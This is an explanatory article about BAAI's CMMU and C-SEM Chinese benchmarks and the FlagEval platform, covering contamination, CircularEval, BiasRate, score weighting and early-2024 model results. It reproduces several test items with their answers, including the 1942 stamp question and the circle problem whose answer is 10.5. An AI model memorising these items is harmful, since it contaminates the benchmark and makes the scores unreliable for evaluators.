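# CMMU and C-SEM: two Chinese-language tests on BAAI's FlagEval platform

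## What the two tests are for and how they fit into FlagEval

CMMU and C-SEM are two sets of Chinese test questions for AI models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, made both and links them to FlagEval, its platform for testing large models. CMMU contains 3,603 school-exam questions that combine text with images. It tests whether multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, can solve the problems that Chinese pupils meet from primary school through high school. C-SEM tests whether language models understand what Chinese words and sentences mean, for instance which sense an ambiguous word has in a given sentence.

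### FlagEval

BAAI unveiled FlagEval on 10 June 2023. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue et al., 2023) lists eight Chinese evaluation projects that came out between 25 April and 15 June 2023, and FlagEval was the seventh. At first, FlagEval mostly used questions written by others. Its multiple-choice questions came from C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), a set called GaoKao2023, and a Chinese translation of MMLU, a well-known English test of knowledge. Its open-ended questions came from the Chinese Linguistics & Cognition Challenge. People graded the answers to 190 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers to another 550 questions, which it had also drafted.

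In *CLEVA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted 22 existing Chinese datasets in FlagEval and judged the coverage too thin. They were presenting a rival platform, which is a reason to discount their judgment somewhat, but FlagEval did rely on existing datasets. CMMU and C-SEM came later, when BAAI was writing more of its own tests.

FlagEval is both a website where BAAI evaluates models and a toolkit that anyone can download. BAAI says the project evaluates foundation models, pre-training algorithms, and methods for fine-tuning or compressing a model, across language, vision, audio and multimodal tasks. The toolkit includes version 1.0 of C-SEM.

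A developer who wanted a FlagEval result in 2023 had to register and apply, according to Zeng and colleagues. Makers of open-weight language models can also use the "Submit" page of the *Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard*, BAAI's public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This leaderboard includes C-SEM. Anyone who needs a score only for internal use can run the public questions locally.

The most recent official description, BAAI's *FlagEval evaluation platform*, dates from April 2025. It reports over 800 open and closed models and more than 40 "capability dimensions", such as reasoning and mathematical skill. It lists CMMU among the project's separate repositories, along with speech recordings of elderly people and small children and a test for hallucination in dialogue. C-SEM is not on that list, but the older toolkit description covers it. The roadmap for 2025 and 2026 includes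 nightly benchmark runs and quarterly leaderboard contests, and is unchanged in a June 2026 copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The FlagEval team has continued to release new work, and CMMU and C-SEM are now among the platform's older parts. In July 2025, *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open framework for multimodal tests that separates running the model from scoring its output. In the same month, *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presented a site for comparing two models side by side, aimed at a Chinese audience, and reported results that differ from those of LM Arena, the best-known site of this kind. In September, Qin, Yue and colleagues (2025) published an evaluation of reasoning models and ROME, a new set of visual reasoning questions. In May 2026, BAAI (whose Chinese name is Zhiyuan) and several partner institutions opened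 FlagSafe, a separate platform for model safety (Taibo, *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released*, 2026).

### Benchmarks, hidden answers and few-shot prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Because the questions stay the same, an evaluator can compare a model from this month with one from last year. Fixed questions also create the main weakness, contamination, which inflates scores. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and if that text includes the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers.

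Test makers respond by withholding some material, and the Chinese tests of 2023 differed in how much they withheld. According to Zeng and colleagues, CMMLU and a test called MMCU published both questions and answers. C-Eval published its questions but kept the answers, so developers had to upload their model's responses to a website for scoring. SuperCLUE published neither. When answers are public, anyone can check a reported score or find out why a model failed, but the answers can also end up in later training data. Outsiders can't check scores on a fully hidden test, so they have to trust the operator.

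Hiding the answers may not be enough either. Li and colleagues argue in the CLEVA paper that test sets are so small, and training corpora so large, that accidental overlap remains likely. They therefore draw a new test set for each round from about nine million question variants. They also describe a stricter arrangement, in which the operator keeps the whole test private and developers hand over their models' weights, but it is unpopular because many companies treat their weights as secret.

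In *CMMU*, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) released 1,800 questions with their answers as a validation set and kept back 1,803 as a test set. A validation score is therefore easy to produce but also easy to contaminate, at least for any model whose training data runs past January 2024. The test set is better protected, but not completely, because its questions come from existing exams that a model could have seen on another website.

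"Few-shot" describes how the evaluator puts the question. In a 5-shot test the prompt contains five solved examples before the real question, and in a zero-shot test it contains none. The difference can be large, as C-Eval results in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) show. These are accuracies in percent on C-Eval's validation questions:

| Model | Zero-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 40.6 | 42.7 |
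| Mixtral-8x7B | 47.3 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 54.0 |
| Chinese-Mixtral | 45.8 | 54.2 |

Chinese-Mixtral gains more than eight points from five examples, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B gains about two. Without examples, the instruction-tuned Mixtral beats the plain one by four points, but with them it narrowly loses. A plain model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so the examples probably help it mostly by showing what an answer should look like. Scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the models were given the same number of examples. He et al. ran all their CMMU tests zero-shot.

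### What was missing in 2023

The Chinese tests that most developers reported in 2023 were written exams. C-Eval (Huang, Bai and colleagues, *C-EVAL*) has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, at four levels of difficulty. CMMLU (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *CMMLU*) covers the natural and social sciences, engineering and the humanities. Each CMMLU question is text with four options, and the answer is a single letter (EvalScope, *C-MMLU*). These tests were hard at the time, but at least C-Eval no longer is. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model tops LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page with 92.8%.

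The CMMU paper criticizes multiple-choice tests for two reasons. A model that only picks a letter never has to produce an answer of its own, so its score doesn't show whether it could. The model may also be guessing, and with four options blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. The paper also describes shortcomings in existing tests with images. According to the paper, ScienceQA and MMMU were in English only, MMBench and SEED-Bench mainly tested common sense, and fewer than a third of the questions in the multilingual M3Exam had an image.

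CMMU was meant to fill all of these gaps together. It is in Chinese and covers seven school subjects, and He and colleagues say every question needs both the picture and the text. It has ordinary multiple-choice questions, multiple-response questions, where one to four of the options are correct and the model must find them all, and fill-in-the-blank questions with no options. One sample in the conference version, *CMMU* (2024), shows an American postage stamp from July 1942, and the model must identify its greatest historical value; three of the four options are correct. Another shows a chord and a moving point on a circle, and the model must find the largest possible sum of two lengths. The answer is 10.5, which would be hard to guess.

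BAAI built C-SEM to test a model's understanding of meaning more directly than an exam does. A model that fails a chemistry question on an exam may not know the chemistry or may have misread the sentence, and the score doesn't separate the two. C-SEM tests meaning at the word and sentence levels, with four tasks that cover how words relate, how sentences relate, word senses and figures of speech. According to the toolkit description, it also draws on human habits of language cognition and examines a model's "thinking" process. The format doesn't support the claim about "thinking", because all four are classification tasks and the score depends only on which labels the model chose, not on how it chose them.

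C-SEM was not the only test of its kind. In August 2023, CLEVA had a group of five language tasks, including classical Chinese and converting characters to pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters). FlagEval had used the Chinese Linguistics & Cognition Challenge since its launch, but a human or GPT-4 has to grade that test's free-form answers. Classification is much cheaper to score, and two evaluators who run it the same way should get the same score.

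### Was CMMU the first of its kind?

He and colleagues call CMMU the first Chinese benchmark that is both multimodal and made up of several question types, but CMMMU, a college-level test by Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), was probably first. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv three days earlier. Its 12,012 questions, all in Chinese and with images, consist of 7,738 multiple-choice, 2,998 fill-in-the-blank and 1,276 true-or-false questions. These counts come from a later revision of the paper, so the first version could have had a different mix of question types.

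It is doubtful that even multiple-response questions set CMMU apart. Zhang and colleagues do not count them as a question type, but the sample prompt in EvalScope's documentation for *CMMMU* includes a note that a question may have one correct option or several.

The two papers appeared three days apart, so neither team could have taken much account of the other, and the overlap looks unintentional. Zhang and colleagues also overreach when they call CMMMU the first multimodal question-answering benchmark in a Chinese context, because the comparison table in the CMMU paper lists MMBench, from 2023, as having questions in both English and Chinese.

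That comparison table contains two errors. It lists MMMU as multiple-choice only, as does the text of the paper, but Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, count 10,861 multiple-choice questions and 689 open ones, so about 6% of MMMU has no answer options. The error is small, but it concerns the feature that *CMMU* presents as new. The table also says that MMLU includes images, although Yue and colleagues describe it as text-only. Both errors remain in the version published at the IJCAI conference later in 2024. For facts about another benchmark, that benchmark's own paper is a safer source.

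A narrower claim remains, that CMMU is a school-level test in Chinese that counts and scores multiple-response questions separately. This matters more to someone choosing a test than which came first. CMMU tests what a good high-school student knows, while CMMMU requires university knowledge of subjects such as accounting, pharmacy and mechanical engineering. CMMMU also excludes every question that four language models could all solve without the picture, a precaution that He and colleagues do not describe for CMMU.

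### Four names that look alike

CMMU, CMMMU, CMMLU and MMMU turn up in the same score tables, and one letter is easily lost.

| | CMMU | CMMMU | CMMLU | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | English |
| Images | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Level | primary to high school | college | basic schooling to professional | college |
| Subjects | 7 | 30 | 67 | 30 |
| Questions | 3,603 | 12,012 | about 11,500 | 11,550 |
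| Validation set | 1,800 | 900 | – | 900 |
| Question types | multiple-choice, multiple-response, fill-in-the-blank | multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false | multiple-choice | multiple-choice, some open |

CMMMU is the Chinese counterpart of MMMU and closely follows its procedure. CMMU is not based on MMMU in this way, and CMMLU does not involve images.

The names do get mixed up in practice. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, loads the college-level dataset and titles its page "CMMMU", but the page's description begins with "CMMU". The CMMU paper makes a similar mistake in a sentence about MMMU, where it says that the questions of "CMMU" come from college exams and textbooks, although CMMU is not a college-level test.

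An error like this can change a reported score a lot. In the test makers' own evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored about 31% on CMMU, 44% on CMMMU and 56% on MMMU. CMMU, the school test, gave the lowest score partly because it gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. If a table doesn't make clear which test it covers, the number of questions or subjects is usually enough to identify it. For example, a test with 30 subjects or 900 validation questions can't be CMMU.

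CMMLU's name can also cause confusion. EvalScope and the Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard both write it as "C-MMLU", and the leaderboard's code shows that the column holds CMMLU results. The "Chinese_MMLU" that FlagEval used at its launch is a different dataset, a translation of the English MMLU, so old FlagEval scores under that name are not comparable with CMMLU scores.

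## How to run and score CMMU

### The questions

Mathematics is the largest of CMMU's seven subjects, with about 22% of the 3,603 questions. Biology, chemistry, geography and physics have 14 or 15% each, and politics and history about 10% each. By level, 1,697 questions are for middle school, 1,656 for high school and 250 for primary school. The primary-school questions are all mathematics, so a primary-school score measures only mathematics.

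CMMU has 2,710 multiple-choice questions (with three or four options each), 254 multiple-response questions and 639 fill-in-the-blank questions. Some fill-in-the-blank questions had many parts, so He and colleagues split the 639 into 1,632 sub-questions, 83% of which have one blank.

The team extracted the text and images from PDF files and converted the formulas into LaTeX, a standard format for typesetting mathematics. They then checked the questions by hand, removing images that were blurry or below "50×50 dpi" (they probably meant pixels) and questions that the software had parsed wrongly, and correcting faulty formulas. Experienced teachers labelled 2,885 questions normal and 718 hard. These labels are rough because the teachers relied on their own judgment, and the paper doesn't report how often two teachers agreed. About 72% of the questions have a written explanation of the answer,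 which helps an evaluator work out why a model failed.

### Can outsiders still use the test set?

He and colleagues released the 1,800 validation questions under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They wrote on the dataset's page that FlagEval would host the 1,803 test questions and that users could upload their models to the platform.

It is unclear whether FlagEval still accepts these submissions. The dataset's change log on Hugging Face has no entries after 29 January 2024. The 2025 FlagEvalMM paper lists the datasets behind FlagEval's leaderboard for vision-language models, which include the college-level CMMMU but not CMMU. A developer who needs a test-set score should ask BAAI before planning around it. A new CMMU score from anyone outside BAAI is probably a validation-set score.

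### One question of each type

A multiple-choice biology question shows a numbered diagram of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and asks which of four statements is correct. The answer is C, that parts 2, 3 and 4 make up the synapse. Only the diagram shows what the numbers refer to, so the model needs it to answer.

The multiple-response question about the American stamp of July 1942 offers four accounts of its historical value:

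- A: it reflects the American stance on China's resistance to Japan.
- B: it indicates that the United States saw common ground between the two countries' systems.
- C: it corroborates the Chinese territory that the United States recognized.
- D: it confirms that a global anti-fascist alliance had formed.

The first three are correct. A model that answers "ABC" gets the point, while "AB" and "ABCD" both get nothing.

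The fill-in-the-blank question about a circle asks for the largest possible value of GE + FH, and the expected answer is 10.5. The English translation in the paper leaves out the lengths, but the answer fits a circle of radius 7 with a chord AB and a moving point C on the circle, where angle ACB is 30°. In that setup, E and F are the midpoints of AC and BC, and the line through them meets the circle at G and H. AB is 7 long, so EF, which is half of AB, is 3.5. GE + FH equals GH − EF, which is largest when GH is a diameter, giving 14 − 3.5 = 10.5. The model has to give the number but doesn't have to show its working.

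### Prompts, limits and reading the answers

He et al. used one zero-shot Chinese prompt per question type for all models. In translation, the multiple-choice prompt is "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly". The multiple-response prompt also calls for letters directly and adds that more than one option may be correct. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the model must complete each blank with a word or phrase and separate the answers to multiple blanks with semicolons.

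| Question type | Temperature | Output limit | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 0 | 10 tokens | the right letter in every rotation |
| Multiple-response | 0 | 10 tokens | exactly the right set of letters |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.2 | 128 tokens | GPT-4 judges the answer correct |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so a second run should give almost the same answers. At 0.2, the fill-in answers can vary a little. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much the score varies from run to run.

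The scoring keeps only the last line of each response. For the two question types with options, it extracts the letters from that line. For fill-in-the-blank questions, GPT-4 receives the text of the question, the expected answer and the model's response, but not the picture. It returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, with a short reason if the answer is wrong. Exact text matching would be too strict, since "21/2" and "10.5" are the same answer. The CMMU paper doesn't report checking GPT-4's verdicts against human graders. An evaluator who uses a different judge should name it, because a more lenient one would raise the score.

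A model that gives its letter first and explains it on the next line loses the point, because the explanation is then the last line. A model that begins by restating the question may reach the 10-token limit before it gives a letter. Models that ignore the requested format can therefore score near zero whatever they know, so it is worth reading some raw responses before drawing conclusions about a model's knowledge from such a score.

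Models that reason before they answer are a bigger problem. If their reasoning counts towards the 10-token limit, the response stops before the answer. The evaluator has to raise the limit and separate the final answer from the reasoning, so the score no longer reflects the published settings. He and colleagues tested GPT-4V with a step-by-step prompt on 500 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions. They reported the kinds of mistakes it made but not its accuracy, so the paper has no baseline for models that reason first.

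### CircularEval

He and colleagues took CircularEval from MMBench. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question as many times as it has options. Each time, every option moves one place to the right, and the last one moves to the front. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. The paper illustrates this with a question about the volume of a solid:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
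| Original order | 7 | 13 | 17 | 34 |
| First shift | 34 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Second shift | 17 | 34 | 7 | 13 |
| Third shift | 13 | 17 | 34 | 7 |

If the right answer were 13, the model would have to reply B, C, D and A in turn.

A random guesser has a one-in-four chance on each rotation of a four-option question, so it gets all four rotations right on one question in 256. With three options, it passes one in 27. A model that always answers A is right in only one rotation of each question, so it never passes. If each four-option question were asked only once, both would score around 25%. CMMU doesn't rotate its multiple-response questions, which have 15 possible sets of letters. A random guess is therefore right one time in 15, more often than on four-option multiple-choice questions.

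CircularEval also lowers the scores of good models. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently in each rotation, passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the four-option questions. At 70% accuracy, it passes only 24%. A model that always picks the right answer but garbles the formatting of one response in ten at random would also pass about 66%.

A real model's errors are not independent, because a model that can answer a question will usually pick the right answer under any letter. If 90% of its answers are right, its pass rate can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the model gets the same questions wrong every time, and 60% if no question has more than one error. Nobody can therefore convert a CircularEval score into ordinary accuracy or back. It is better to report both, and OpenCompass' *circular eval*, a guide to another evaluation toolkit, has an example that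 does this for C-Eval.

Scores from a single pass can mislead. *ABCD* (2026) tested thirteen open models on multiple-choice questions made of random words, with one random option marked as correct. Guessing should give 25%, but several models scored above 95% by picking up patterns in the test's format. CircularEval stops a model from gaining by favouring one letter, but it can't remove clues that move with the right option, such as when correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones.

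The rotations increase the number of prompts needed to run CMMU. The validation set's 1,355 multiple-choice questions need up to 5,420 prompts. If each fill-in sub-question gets its own prompt, a full run takes up to about 6,350 prompts, plus about 800 calls to the judge.

### BiasRate

He and colleagues defined BiasRate to measure position bias, which CircularEval only penalizes. In the preprint, they called rotation and measurement together "ShiftCheck". The conference version drops that name and uses "Positional Error Variance".

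BiasRate uses only the multiple-choice questions that the model failed. If there are *m* of them with *n* options each, the model has given *m* × *n* answers. The evaluator counts how often the model chose each letter, divides each count by *m* × *n* to get that letter's share, and takes the variance of the shares.

Suppose a model fails 100 four-option questions. Of its 400 answers, 160 are A, 120 are B, 80 are C and 40 are D, so the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They differ from their average of 0.25 by 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The squares add up to 0.05, and dividing by four gives a BiasRate of 0.0125. Some statistics software divides by three by default, which would give 0.0167, so it helps to check the divisor before comparing two results.

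| What the model does on failed questions | Shares of A, B, C, D | BiasRate |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Always answers A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1875 |
| Chooses all letters equally often | 0.25 each | 0 |
| Always chooses the same wrong content | 0.25 each | 0 |
| Always answers A on half of them, the same wrong content on the other half | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.0469 |

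A model that consistently picks the same wrong answer, whichever letter that answer is given, gets a BiasRate of 0, the same as a model that guesses evenly. This is reasonable for a measure of position bias, but it means a low BiasRate is not evidence of knowledge. Consistent mistakes also lower the BiasRate of a model that is biased on other questions, so two models with the same habit when guessing can get quite different values. In the last row of the table, the model answers A every time on half of the questions it fails, yet its BiasRate is only a quarter of the maximum.

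The formula also assumes that all questions have the same number of options. Three-option questions have no option D, so including them makes a model look slightly biased against D. Computing BiasRate on the four-option questions alone is safer.

The paper doesn't explain how unreadable answers enter the calculation, and this can change the result a lot. For example, a model that answers A half the time and gives no readable letter otherwise has a BiasRate of 0.1875 if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable answers, but 0.0469 if they stay in the total without counting for any letter. Under the second method, a model that never gave a readable answer would get a perfect 0. Anyone comparing BiasRates should check how eval/evaluate.py, the scoring script that He and colleagues supply, treats unreadable answers, and report their share next to the BiasRate.

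SCOPE, a later method by Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), measures position bias more directly. It repeatedly gives the model a prompt with no meaningful content and records which positions the model picks, so firm but wrong beliefs about an answer can't affect the measurement. It then uses the result to place the right answers so that the model no longer gains an advantage from favouring a position.

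### How the overall score is weighted

He and colleagues don't say how they combine the three question types into one overall score, but it is possible to infer this from their results table. On hard multiple-choice questions in the validation set, for example, nine of the ten models have scores that are whole multiples of 1/150, which points to 150 such questions. The same reasoning for the other columns gives these numbers for the validation set:

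| | Normal | Hard | Scored items | Share of score | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 1,205 | 150 | 1,355 | 59% | 75% |
| Multiple-response | 33 | 94 | 127 | 6% | 7% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 507 | 300 | 807 | 35% | 18% |
| Total | 1,745 | 544 | 2,289 | | |

With these numbers, GPT-4V got 390 multiple-choice questions, 29 multiple-response questions and 272 fill-in sub-questions right. That is 691 out of 2,289, or 30.19%, which matches the published score. The same calculation also gives the published scores for Google's Gemini-Pro (21.58%) and for GPT-4V on the test set (30.91% of 2,307 items). Each sub-question therefore almost certainly counts as much as a whole multiple-choice question.

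Fill-in-the-blank questions thus make up 35% of the score but less than 18% of the questions, which raises the overall score of any model that does better on them than on the rest. If every exam question counted equally and accuracy on each type stayed the same, GPT-4V would score about 29.2% instead of 30.2%, and Gemini-Pro about 19.4% instead of 21.6%. Averaging over the 1,800 questions will therefore give a different result from the paper's, even with identical answers.

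Teachers labelled about three quarters of the multiple-response questions as hard, but only 11% of the multiple-choice questions. A gap between a model's normal and hard scores may therefore come partly from the question type, unless the evaluator compares questions of the same type.

### Running CMMU with other tools

The safest way to get a result comparable with the paper's is to use BAAI's own script with the published prompts and limits, because other tools may score the same questions differently.

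EvalScope's *VLM Benchmarks* describes a zero-shot CMMU set-up that uses the validation set and a language model as judge, as in the paper. But EvalScope prompts the model to think step by step on multiple-choice questions and put the answer on the last line, and the description mentions only average accuracy, not CircularEval. Both differences probably raise the score, so EvalScope's CMMU results aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

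BAAI's current toolkit, FlagEvalMM, also needs changes before it can reproduce the original scoring. Its general evaluation code suits CMMU in that it counts an unreadable multiple-choice answer as wrong, requires an exact match for multiple-response questions and removes reasoning text from fill-in answers. However, the default accuracy function stops with an error on multiple-response questions, so the user has to write a replacement. The code also averages the results when a model answers the same question several times, whereas CircularEval requires every answer to be right.

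For CMMU, the language-model judge is a better option than the toolkit's simple rule for fill-in answers, which is too lenient for exams. The rule accepts any line that is more than 70% similar to the expected answer, so it accepts 1943 when the answer is 1942, because three of the four digits match.

FlagEvalMM also removes certain API errors and refusals from the total instead of counting them as wrong, and reports how many it removed. BAAI may have done something similar for the original CMMU results. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus scored 19.46% on the hard multiple-choice questions in the validation set, which fits 29 right answers out of 149, while every other model's score on those questions is a multiple of 1/150.

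## What models scored on CMMU and how to read it

### The ten models of early 2024

He and colleagues tested ten models, and even the best, GPT-4V, got less than a third of the marks. These are the overall scores in percent:

| Model | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 30.19 | 30.91 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 27.51 | 27.73 |
| Gemini-Pro | 21.58 | 22.50 |
| Intern-XComposer-7b | 17.87 | 18.42 |
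| Qwen-VL-Chat-7b | 11.71 | 12.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 11.36 | 11.96 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7b | 8.69 | 8.58 |
| ShareGPT4V-7b | 7.95 | 7.63 |
| CogVLM-7b | 5.55 | 4.90 |
| InstructBLIP-13b | 0.39 | 0.48 |

These scores date from early 2024 and don't show what current models can do. The three closed models (GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Plus and Gemini-Pro) beat all seven open ones. But the open models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how a large open model would have done.

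He and colleagues report different scores for two models on the dataset's Hugging Face page. Intern-XComposer-7b scores 18.65% on the validation set and 19.07% on the test set, and Qwen-VL-Plus scores 26.77% and 26.9%, respectively. The page has not changed since January 2024, and the conference paper came out later that year, so the paper's numbers are safer to quote.

Differences of a point or less mean little. Each half of CMMU has about 2,300 scored items, so a score near 30% has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points. GPT-4V leads Qwen-VL-Plus by about three points in both halves, so its lead is probably real. Qwen-VL-Chat-7b and LLaVA-1.5-13b are effectively tied.

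The top three models ranked in the same order on a similar test, *GAOKAO-MM* (Zong and Qiu, 2024), which uses questions with images from China's college entrance exam. GPT-4V scored 48.1%, Qwen-VL-Plus 41.2% and Gemini-Pro-Vision 35.1%. These scores are 14 to 18 points higher than the models' scores on CMMU's validation set, although entrance-exam questions should be no easier than CMMU's. CMMU's strict CircularEval rule probably explains part of the difference.

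InstructBLIP-13b got only 9 of the 2,289 validation items right. It passed none of the 1,355 multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would have passed about five. The model probably gave unreadable answers or kept choosing the same letter, so its score is poor evidence of its knowledge.

### Subjects and school levels

The scores vary much more by subject than the overall numbers suggest. These percentages combine the validation and test sets:

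| | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Plus | Gemini-Pro | Intern-XComposer-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 49.65 | 49.29 | 41.26 | 33.80 |
| Politics | 45.93 | 52.88 | 30.62 | 30.14 |
| Geography | 35.76 | 37.76 | 27.33 | 22.67 |
| Biology | 33.62 | 29.15 | 26.13 | 18.65 |
| Physics | 28.31 | 17.57 | 18.62 | 12.92 |
| Chemistry | 24.18 | 22.12 | 18.82 | 15.82 |
| Mathematics | 13.24 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 6.02 |
| Primary school | 18.43 | 11.99 | 7.85 | 6.48 |
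| Middle school | 35.37 | 34.79 | 27.78 | 22.07 |
| High school | 27.09 | 22.14 | 17.90 | 15.59 |

Qwen-VL-Plus beat GPT-4V in politics by seven points. The percentages are consistent with 418 scored politics items, so each score has a margin of error of about five points and the true gap could be much smaller. GPT-4V's overall lead comes mainly from the sciences and mathematics. In physics, it was almost 11 points ahead of Qwen-VL-Plus.

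He and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that politics and history depend on knowledge, while physics and mathematics need calculation and reasoning. The 10-token limit on multiple-choice answers probably widened the gap, because it left models no room to work through a problem. If a newer model is allowed to reason before it answers, its score should improve most in mathematics.

GPT-4V did worse on primary-school questions than on high-school questions because all the primary-school questions are mathematics. The published percentages fit 831 scored mathematics items, 293 of them from primary school. On those counts, GPT-4V got 54 of the 293 primary-school items right (18.4%) and 56 of the other 538 (10.4%). Gemini-Pro and Qwen-VL-Plus also did better on primary-school mathematics than on mathematics for older pupils.

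All ten models scored higher on middle-school questions than on high-school questions. The CMMU paper attributes this to the more complex knowledge that high school requires. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report scores for each subject at each level, so differences in the mix of subjects between the two levels could also be part of the reason.

### Are fill-in-the-blank questions harder?

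He and colleagues write that most models are less accurate on fill-in-the-blank and multiple-response questions than on multiple-choice questions. Their own results don't support this for fill-in-the-blank questions. On the validation set, seven of the ten models did better on fill-in-the-blank than on multiple-choice questions among the normal questions, and eight of the ten did among the hard ones. The test set shows the same pattern. These are the validation scores of the top five models, in percent, with normal questions before the slash and hard ones after it:

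| Model | Multiple-choice | Multiple-response | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 30.5 / 14.7 | 21.2 / 23.4 | 35.3 / 31.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 26.3 / 19.5 | 12.5 / 14.9 | 35.0 / 29.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18.4 / 5.3 | 24.2 / 17.0 | 33.5 / 23.3 |
| Intern-XComposer-7b | 22.5 / 8.7 | 3.0 / 4.3 | 17.0 / 11.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7b | 9.7 / 3.3 | 3.0 / 1.1 | 17.4 / 18.7 |

As evidence, the paper cites the five models that scored below 10% on hard fill-in-the-blank questions and the seven that did so on hard multiple-response questions. But eight scored below 10% on hard multiple-choice questions, so by that standard multiple choice was the hardest type.

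CircularEval makes this comparison unfair because a model has to answer a four-option question correctly four times, but a fill-in-the-blank question only once. Suppose a model reliably answers 30.5% of the normal multiple-choice questions, which is GPT-4V's score, and picks at random on the rest. If each question were asked only once, it would score about 48%, well above GPT-4V's 35.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Fill-in-the-blank questions may well be harder in an ordinary exam, but CMMU's scores can't show whether they are.

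The strict rule also affects the ranking. On hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen-VL-Plus beat GPT-4V in both halves. It answered 63 of about 300 correctly, while GPT-4V answered 41. GPT-4V made up for this on normal multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

The multiple-response scores rest on very few questions. GPT-4V got 21.2% on the normal ones in the validation set (7 of 33) and 37.5% in the test set (12 of 32). On the hard multiple-response questions in the validation set, all seven open models scored below the 6.7% expected from random guessing. They may have given a single letter, as they would for a multiple-choice question, but the paper doesn't report how they answered.

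### Position bias

When they failed a multiple-choice question, most of the models chose one or two letters more often than the others. These letters differed from model to model, but no model chose D most often. He and colleagues also found that stronger models, such as GPT-4V, tended to have a lower BiasRate, their measure of how unevenly a model spreads its answers over the letters.

Both findings are tentative. If the calculation includes CMMU's three-option questions, they lower D's share for every model. The link between strength and low bias is based on ten models, and it could also arise because stronger models more often consistently favor a particular wrong answer, which also lowers BiasRate.

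### How GPT-4V went wrong

He and colleagues also asked GPT-4V to answer 500 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions step by step, and sorted its mistakes into three types:

| Type of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35.41% |
| Misread image | 27.48% |
| Misunderstood question | 13.03% |
| Not explained | 24.08% |

The paper doesn't define what these are shares of. They can't be shares of all 500 questions, because every such share would be a multiple of 0.2%. They fit 125, 97 and 46 out of 353. If the 353 are all the flawed answers, GPT-4V answered the other 147 (29%) without a mistake. This is close to the 28.8% it scored without step-by-step reasoning on the validation set's multiple-choice questions, but this reading of the 353 is only an inference.

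The paper gives one example of each type. In the first, a diagram shows two equally long routes between two points. GPT-4V read one as a straight line and the other as a curve, so it wrongly judged one to be longer.

In the second example, an object flies off a table. The question asks for its mechanical energy at a lower point, counting the tabletop as zero potential energy and ignoring air resistance. Energy is conserved, so the answer is the kinetic energy at the start, ½mv₀². GPT-4V noted this conservation, but then wrote that potential energy increases as the object falls, and subtracted it.

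In the third example, two squares with areas of 25 and 16 overlap, and the question asks for the difference in area between the parts outside the overlap. GPT-4V made up an overlap of 1 and calculated 24 − 15 = 9, which is the right answer. He and colleagues write that a lucky answer like this can't pass CircularEval. But the overlap cancels out, so any made-up value gives 9. A model that made this mistake every time would still choose the right option in every rotation.

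The largest category is faulty reasoning, so better image recognition alone would not have fixed most of GPT-4V's mistakes. The exact shares are less reliable, because nearly a quarter of the cases have no explanation and the paper doesn't report who sorted the mistakes or how often two people agreed.

### Has anyone tested newer models?

There seems to be no published CMMU score for a model released in 2025 or 2026, and BAAI appears to have moved on to other tests. In the FlagEvalMM paper, He and colleagues mention CMMU only as earlier work on Chinese school content. Their leaderboard tests Chinese general knowledge with CMMMU, their own questions, and CII-Bench, which covers the deeper meaning of Chinese images. They chose the leaderboard's datasets partly to avoid contamination and saturation (scores so high that a test no longer separates good models), but they don't say whether either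 problem was why they left out CMMU.

FlagEvalMM may not include CMMU. Its *Evaluator Module* page describes special scoring code for MMMU but none for CMMU, and the examples in its *Quick Start* run MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MM-Vet v2 and OCRBench. Neither page lists every task, so users who want to run CMMU with FlagEvalMM can check the "tasks" folder in the code first. If CMMU isn't there, they have to write a configuration file and a data conversion script, then register the new task.

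EvalScope still supports CMMU, so a new score may well have been produced with it. Because EvalScope's setup is probably easier than the paper's, a score of 60% would not mean that a model is twice as good as GPT-4V was in 2024.

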